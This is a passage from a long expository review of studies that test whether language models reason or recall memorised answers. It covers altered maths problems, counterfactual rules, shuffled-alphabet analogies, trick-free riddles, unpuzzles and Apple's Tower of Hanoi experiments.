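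The re-analysis also cast doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same average and standard deviation on the altered questions for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version also share a figure. This looks like a copying error. In the new runs, the two versions of Gemma 7B scored 47.7% and 22.8%. Two of the four significant differences in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis, including the only improvement, come from Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

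The researchers re-tested only models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and none from OpenAI. Their results therefore undermine the general conclusion drawn in 2024, but they don't show how well larger models reason.

### Clauses that add nothing

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic, which Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine, came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the altered questions without such clauses to 63.1% on questions with them, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for every model.

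It is less clear what these results mean. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, and most of the models did no better. They saw this as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that it might equally suggest a failure to match patterns, since a model good at copying solutions had eight to copy from.

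Another possibility is that the models took the clauses for hints, since most of the information in a school problem is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tested this idea on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 altered questions. These lowered scores much as Apple's had. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected one in which a referee later reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers, because that plausibly changes the score. It kept one mentioning that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. On the remaining questions, the clauses lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

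The post presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the leading models. But GPT-4o's drop disappeared too, and that was the same version that was current in 2024. At least for that model, the choice of clauses explains the change, not progress since then.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain everything. In another of the original examples, a shopper asks what to pay now, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off, which is hard to defend as a reading of the question. The filter may also have made the test too easy, because a language model may label as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead language models, leaving only harmless ones. Claude Opus, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops were negligible with its selection too. With 117 questions, the margin of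 error is about 4 points for a model that scores 95%, so the test could have missed a small effect. Neither study gave the questions to people, which would show how often they also take the extra clause as a hint.

### A new story with the same calculation

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) kept the numbers and the answer of each problem but changed what it was about. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a rumour. Language models wrote the new versions, and two people checked each one. The researchers tested 14 models or settings, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, at least five times per question. They also applied the method to the GSM-Symbolic questions and to GSM-Plus, an older collection of altered GSM8K problems. The table gives the average drop from the original GSM8K score in percentage points.

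| Starting questions | Story unchanged | New story |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | – | 4.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Simple paraphrases of GSM8K problems lowered scores by only 1.2 points. New stories caused statistically significant drops for all 14 models, and models trained to reason did only slightly better than the others. GPT-5.1, at its medium reasoning setting, lost 11.8 points when problems had a new story as well as new names and numbers.

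The size of these drops depends on how the researchers selected the questions. They gave the new versions to three other models and discarded many of the versions that all three solved. This removes easy variants, so scores on the rest will tend to be lower even for a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on the story. With the strictest filter, the average drop reached about 28% of the original score.

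Some of the rewritten problems are also harder. In one version, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. In another, the shopper ends up with 1% of the money, so the solver first has to work out that this is $11. Other versions mixed dollars and cents, and some models misread $1,200 as $12. These mistakes are real weaknesses, but people might also make more mistakes on these versions, and the study has no human baseline.

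Two other observations suggest memorisation more directly. Some faulty rewrites had changed the numbers so that the original answer was no longer correct, but the models sometimes gave it anyway. Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from other benchmarks, and scores fell by about 5% on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. We would expect this if models had memorised more of the older tests, though the three benchmarks also test different skills.

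### Taking away the right answer

In a multiple-choice test, a model may recognise the right option without working anything out. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct, so the model could no longer pick a familiar phrase and had to reject every other option. They tested 16 models this way on MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions.

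Every model lost between 10% and 93% of its original score. On the English version of MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and a distilled version of R1, had the smallest relative drops.

Random guessing would give about 25%, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest it did so because "none of the others" is usually wrong in ordinary tests. A model that has learned this has picked up a poor cue, but it may still know the subject. The researchers also didn't ask the models to think step by step. The two reasoning models did so anyway, so their advantage may come partly from being able to check each option.

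The evidence that memorisation caused the drops is weak. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, but the two sets also differ in difficulty. In both datasets, the 2025 paper's averages show slightly larger drops on translations than on questions in their original language, although the paper reports the opposite as a sign of contamination. The published version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the differences between languages minimal.

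Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, improved on the design and used newer models. They removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told the model that abstaining was right if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose a point. To separate failure to abstain from not knowing the answer, they looked only at questions that a model had solved in all three runs of the ordinary test. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

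Ordinary scores don't reveal this failure, since GPT-5 had scored 98.3% on the original questions. But the failure rate depends heavily on the instructions. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned that there might be no valid answer, and 31.2% when it mentioned only the penalty. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. A model may well calculate the right answer, fail to find it in the list and pick the closest option, as a student who suspects a misprint might. An evaluator would have to read the model's work to tell this apart from a lucky choice among familiar options.

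Even a change that leaves the correct answer in place can lower a score. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) puts the options of several questions into one shared pool. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knows 85% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 89%, but in a large pool its guesses rarely succeed. The remaining few points may be lost because a longer list is harder, or because it lacks clues that a short list provides.

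### When the score doesn't drop

A model can do equally well on altered questions without reasoning. For example, a program could store the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, each with its formula. Given a problem, it would find the matching template and put the problem's numbers into the formula. It would solve all 5,000 variants but fail on any problem that doesn't match a stored template.

Olmo 3 was trained on near-copies of MuSR stories. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so developers can also generate as many variants of those problems as they like and train on them. A steady score is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning when the evaluator invents the change after the model's training has ended.

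A score can also be stable under one kind of change but not another. GPT-4o's score held steady with new names and numbers but fell sharply when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause. Whether or not the added clauses were fair, the steady score did not predict the drop.

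## Can the model cope when the rules or the answer of a familiar problem change?

A program that stores a formula for every type of problem can still solve a problem when its names and numbers change, but gives a wrong answer when the rule behind the formula changes. A counterfactual variant is a familiar task with a changed rule, so the general procedure still works but remembered answers don't.

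### One task under two sets of rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w:

y = f_w(x).

For addition, x is a pair of numbers, such as 27 and 65, and w includes the base they are written in. In base 10, 7 + 5 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 92. Base 9 has no digit 9, so we carry whenever a column reaches nine. Now 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column adds up to exactly nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 103.

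If both versions are equally hard, a model that has learned to add column by column should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. A model that mostly remembers base-10 sums should do worse in base 9 and may well answer 92.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each variant with a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

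They applied this design to 11 tasks. In one, the model had to predict the output of programs in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives u in Python and t in ThonPy. Other variants swapped the knights and bishops in chess, retuned a guitar, turned a map around, or inverted one rule of the card game SET. The table gives some of GPT-4's results in per cent, from runs where it wrote out its steps.

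| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Placing three objects in a room | Directions rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Verb comes last | 76.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 |
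| Guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0 | 100 |

Misunderstanding the rules explains few of GPT-4's errors. It solved 38.6% of the base-9 sums and failed 10% of the checks on whether it understood base 9. Even if it had misunderstood the base in 10% of the sums and got all of those wrong, it would have solved only 43% of the rest (38.6 / 0.9). In the rotation test, it passed every comprehension check but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 cases.

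GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 also did worse on the variants. Most scores were still better than guessing, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions. All four models are obsolete, but Wu and colleagues' cautions about the design still apply.

### Difficulty, familiarity and practice

A variant may be harder than the original. Sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for the second note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in D flat major may recall it in C major first and then shift it, taking two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists for some of these comparisons.

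But difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. When GPT-4 answered without writing steps, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9. Base 8 is no easier, but it is much more common in text because programmers use it. GPT-4 also did better in base 16, which programmers also use, than in base 11. With map directions, its performance dropped least when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because some plotting software draws the vertical axis upside down.

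So a model's score on a variant depends partly on how common the variant is, and a good score may also come from familiarity. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models could check how often each variant appeared in the training data. Some variants also allow a shortcut. If researchers make a logic problem absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model can reverse the substitution, recall the original problem and answer correctly.

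Models that did better at a task under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed rules too, and the guitar chords that were easier for GPT-4 in standard tuning were also easier for it in other tunings. Wu and colleagues infer that ordinary test scores carry information about general ability, and that one model can both reason and recite. There were exceptions to this pattern. When they rotated the map by 180 degrees, PaLM 2's score rose from 84% to 91%, while GPT-4's fell from 98% to 9%.

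Adding 16 solved sums to the prompt closed much of the gap. GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8, the same as in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained in base 9, but the improvement is at least as informative. Sixteen two-digit sums contain only 32 single-digit additions, while the addition table for base 9 has 81 entries, so GPT-4 could not have looked up most of what it needed in the examples. It must have been able to apply a fairly general procedure that it rarely used when told only the base. Much of the original drop was therefore a failure of elicitation, meaning the prompt did not bring out the model's best performance.

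The study has no human baseline. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do worse against the clock but manage with enough time.

### The shuffled alphabet

Researchers disagreed about whether a variant of some letter puzzles had introduced a second obstacle. In one such puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most puzzles of this kind, and credited it with an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

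Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that similar puzzles might be on the internet. They gave GPT-3 puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet and puzzles with bigger jumps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type. Lewis and Mitchell ran a more systematic version of this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the whole alphabet with a row of symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle.

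On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 averaged 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was, but the models did worse as it became stranger, especially with symbols. This difference shrank on harder puzzles because both people and models did badly. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) later found that Llama 3.1 70B also became less accurate as the alphabet moved further from the usual order.

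GPT-4 understood the new alphabets in a basic sense. When given a letter, it always named the next one correctly, and it named the one before it correctly at least 97% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting. Suppose that in a shuffled alphabet b f z t n are the sixth to tenth letters and p d i c s are the 21st to 25th. If b f z t becomes b f z n, what should p d i c become? On their account, a solver has to turn the letters into positions. The first string changes from 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10, so p d i c, which is 21 22 23 24, should become 21 22 23 25, or p d i s. Language models of the time were known to count badly, so they might fail this problem even if they could reason by analogy.

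To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the positions of the letters. It then did about as well as people (the difference was not statistically significant), while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Webb and colleagues also point out that 46% of the model's mistakes followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

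Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver needs only the idea of a next letter and the alphabet on the page to see that s comes after c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. Douglas Hofstadter invented these puzzles and meant them to exclude arithmetic on letters. Lewis and Mitchell added that running code helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or repairing a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues had not tried it on the symbol alphabets.

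They are right that an inability to count is a poor explanation for GPT-4's mistakes on puzzles that move one step along the alphabet, since GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter. It is a better explanation for mistakes on puzzles with jumps of two, which both people and GPT-4 found harder.

The experiment with code also has a confound. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, but they didn't restrict the version with code, which typically wrote a long chain of thought. Its better score could have come from the code, the chain of thought or both. Lewis and Mitchell's own tests had the same limitation. They deliberately used simple prompts and left chains of thought and reasoning models for later work, whereas the people in their study could look back at the alphabet and think before typing. The exchange does show that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles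 when it could use code and write a chain of thought, and that it often failed when it had to answer immediately.

Lewis and Mitchell found an even sharper contrast with number grids, which Webb and colleagues had invented for their original study. Each is a three-by-three grid with one cell missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern. With the missing cell in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people 71.5%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell elsewhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the missing cell was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's score or people's.

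Language models learn to continue text in pre-training, and filling in the last cell of a grid is a way of continuing text. That may be why the position of the gap mattered so much. The symbols also had a different role in the grids. Solving the letter puzzles required using the symbols' unfamiliar order, but Lewis and Mitchell had left patterns that depend on order out of the grids.

### Making a familiar problem easier

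A model may score lower on a variant because the variant is harder than the original. Evaluators can rule that out by changing a familiar problem to make it easier. If the score still falls, the likely cause is that the problem looks like one with a different answer.

An early example concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a "chocolate" label. She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-old children, even new ones written by a research assistant. But in 2023, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often answered as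 if she couldn't see inside.

The same review offers the innocent explanation that a model trained only on text may struggle to infer what Sam can see, because it has never looked through a transparent bag. That doesn't explain the failures on another of Ullman's variants, described in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), which doesn't depend on seeing anything. In this version, someone Sam trusts tells her what is in the bag. She should believe that person over the label, but some models still answered according to the label.

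*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same idea to riddles and also tested people. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

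They asked nine models all 60 questions ten times, and asked 100 people six questions each. A language model graded the models' answers, and its grades agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the percentage of genuine riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
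|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered ones. If the researchers had reported one score for both kinds, people and models would have looked about equally good, at 65.8% and 67.9%.

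Fascendini and colleagues also classified each answer as literal or inventive (relying on wordplay or some other unusual reading). When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they usually answered as if it still contained a trick, and 90.8% of these mistakes were inventive. People's mistakes on the genuine riddles were more varied, and 57.6% of them came from reading the question literally.

The completion test, borrowed from the study that tried it on MATH-500, links these mistakes to memory. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them, but this might only mean that stronger models are better at both. A second analysis looked at individual riddles and controlled for differences between models. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version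 were only 0.76 times as high. At those odds, a model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle 50% of the time would solve it about 43% of the time.

A model that remembers the original riddle can still avoid the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6%. Gemini used an inventive reading in about 3% of its attempts at the altered versions, compared with about 78% for Claude.

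Some of the altered questions are odd. The intended answer to "I have cities, houses, forests, trees, water, and fish" is the Earth or a country, but a map might also show all of these. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also suggests that something needs explaining. But Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, and people got four in five of the same questions right, so poor wording can't be the main reason for the models' scores.

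The main limitation is that every model ran with extended reasoning off. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to work through the problem. People had no time limit and could reconsider their answers, while the models mostly could not. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the same models would do with a chain of thought. Fascendini and colleagues turned off reasoning for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept timing out, a practical problem that would not affect a developer testing its own model.

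### Tests with reasoning switched on

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles with the difficulty removed. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

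The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all of them to end up maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of three at the start. The same goes for the other colours, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a different yellow one, after which they are all maroon.

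Four people graded the answers to 97 such pairs. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the unpuzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The reasoning models did better overall, but they were still less accurate on the trivial versions of the puzzles.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with new stories to check whether the models could handle the easy logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. If the familiar wording had caused the failures, scores should rise with the new stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64 problems.

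| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models that took this test did better with the new story, which is good evidence that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the mistakes. The effect was smaller in the best reasoning models. For o3 it was 5 points, or about three problems, and on this subset o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Resemblance can't account for all the mistakes, because even with a new story o3 missed a fifth of the problems, which were supposed to be obvious. Malek and colleagues did not test the problems on people, so it isn't clear how many were that easy.

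The written solutions make the influence of memory easier to see. In 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 solutions, the graders found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. These 34 included 30 of the model's 36 wrong answers, and 20 of those 30 followed the original solution almost exactly.

A right answer could hide the same fault. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it got there by reworking the proof for the original puzzle and finding that the contradiction no longer arose. That removes one obstacle but doesn't prove that the answer is yes. Its response missed the simple solution, which is to pair up the purple and yellow chameleons. A test that marks only the final answer would give o1 full credit.

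*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. "Phantom recall" means confidently giving the solution to a puzzle that the model wasn't asked. Leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. Prompts that encouraged more structured thinking reliably helped but did not close the gap.

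More reasoning can also lead a model away from the correct answer. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows month by month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never changes. A model without extended reasoning gave that answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial, assumed that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci numbers. A comprehension check would not have caught this error, because the model had taken in the new condition before dismissing it.

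The evidence from altered theory-of-mind stories seems to favour reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust to changes much like Ullman's. In one variant, Jake finds a see-through box of toys labelled "nike shoes". In others, a friend has told him to ignore the label, or he comes to a road sign but can't read.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of extended reasoning, because o3 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its chain of thought. A cleaner test would run one current model on the same altered riddles with reasoning on and off.

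### Following a rule that contradicts what the model knows

The best current models can cope with new rules, as they did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But in those games, nothing familiar conflicted with what the models observed. An altered puzzle, by contrast, tests whether a model can disregard an answer that its training makes likely.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) studied this conflict with logical arguments. "All siameses are cats, and all cats are felines, so all siameses are felines" is valid and has a true conclusion. "All felines are cats, and all cats are siameses, so all felines are siameses" is also valid, but its conclusion is false. The models were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

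Across six sets of problems, 11 models, including o3-mini and a Llama model distilled from R1, averaged 72% when the content agreed with what they knew and 58% when it conflicted. Longer arguments did not widen the gap, so the models weren't simply losing track of the steps. The form of the argument mattered more, with a small gap for "if P then Q; P; so Q" and a gap of more than 30 points for some forms that involve negation.

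People make the same kind of mistake. They tend to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. This bias can also raise scores, since a model that accepted every believable conclusion would be right about all the valid arguments with true conclusions without following any of them. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from familiar problems that the model got right without following the argument.

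Small models can fail more badly. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper interpreted the chains of thought as evidence that the models had recited what they knew instead of applying the new premise.

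A failure on a question labelled "counterfactual" may not involve such a conflict. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the word for questions about what would have happened. For example, if a program adds a hidden number to its input and turned 3 into 8, what would it have returned for 5? The solver must first infer that the hidden number is 5, then compute the answer, 10. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect when they only had to apply a change to a program, but got fewer than half right when they also had to infer something hidden. This drop isn't evidence of recitation, because the questions contain an extra step.

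Joishy and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by asking the model whether an argument's conclusion was believable before asking whether the argument was valid. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The extra question may work partly as a hint, because it alerts the model to the conflict the test is about. But a hint can't give a model the ability to follow an argument, so where the question helped, the models must already have had that ability and failed to use it when the conclusion looked wrong.

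## Does failure on longer puzzles show that the reasoning was never real?

An evaluator can also make a puzzle longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the same procedure works for three disks and for ten. A model that has learned the procedure should be able to solve the larger puzzles, while a model that has only memorized short solutions should fail at sizes it has rarely seen.

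In June 2025, a team at Apple that included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers applied this method to reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems. Critics replied that the tests had measured something other than this ability.

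### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team turned to puzzles because mathematics tests had given ambiguous results. On MATH-500, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could write the same total number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. The larger lead might mean that reasoning models were better at hard problems, or that the newer test was less contaminated. People scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the models scored lower, which suggests that contamination played a part.

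| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed at size N |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for N = 3 |
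| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly proportional to N |

The Hanoi formula follows from the standard solution, which is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, up to 255 for eight disks.

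The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its ordinary model, V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a Qwen model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program then replayed the listed moves. It accepted any legal solution, however long, but failed any attempt with an illegal move.

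### Three regimes and a collapse

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. In one example with two disks, Claude found the three-move solution and then repeated it six times, partly because its reasoning raised the possibility of a typo in the description of the goal. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored almost nothing on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues call these three regimes. In a journal club discussion that shares their paper's title, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shin (2025) points out that they drew the boundaries from the models' scores rather than from an independent measure of difficulty. The regimes therefore describe the results without explaining them.

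Accuracy dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude scored a little under 80% on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and almost never succeeded with eight. The chain of thought got longer with puzzle size at first, then shorter as accuracy approached zero, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

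### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it makes M moves without an error is

p^M.

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect runs at 99% per move | Perfect runs at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
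| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves looks competent with five disks and hopeless with nine, even though its procedure and its error rate are the same throughout. The fall is steep because each extra disk requires the previous solution twice, plus one move. If S(N) is the chance of success with N disks, then

S(N + 1) = p × S(N)².

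This is enough to explain R1's collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and essentially none of the nine-disk ones. The formula predicts a success rate of about 3% with nine disks, and a model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts nearly half the time.

A model with a constant error rate per move that succeeds 80% of the time with seven disks should succeed about 64% of the time with eight. Claude almost never did, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. The positions of its first errors also suggest this. With eight disks, they typically came around move 40 to 50, although Claude usually got through all 127 moves with seven. With 12 disks, it sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with ten.

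Shin argues that every Hanoi move is equally difficult, so a model that gets the early moves right and a later one wrong is probably not reasoning systematically. The arithmetic shows that a systematic but slightly unreliable solver would do the same. The rising error rate is better evidence for Shin's conclusion, because it means the model did not apply the same procedure equally well at every size. It may have had more trouble keeping track of the disks in a longer text, or switched to a less careful method.

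*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the puzzle with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put the fifth-smallest disk on top of the third-smallest. It continued for about 40 more moves, stopped at move 63, and wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg. A solution of 63 moves is the right length for six disks.

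In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply to a related objection, that random token choice caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a long answer gives them more chances to pick an unlikely one. The researchers therefore set R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse, failing completely at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice did not cause the collapse. But the most probable token is sometimes wrong too, and those errors accumulate in the same way.

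Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answers that we built computers to be more reliable than people. That is a good reason to care about the failures, but a solver that makes a mistake at move 100 may still have had a procedure. Apple's study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether their error rates would also rise with the number of disks.

### Did the models run out of room?

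*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply to Apple. Lawsen says that Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment argued that the models had failed because the answers were too long to write out. Its first version assumed that the models had to repeat the full list of moves at every step, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop them at six or seven disks, close to where they had failed.

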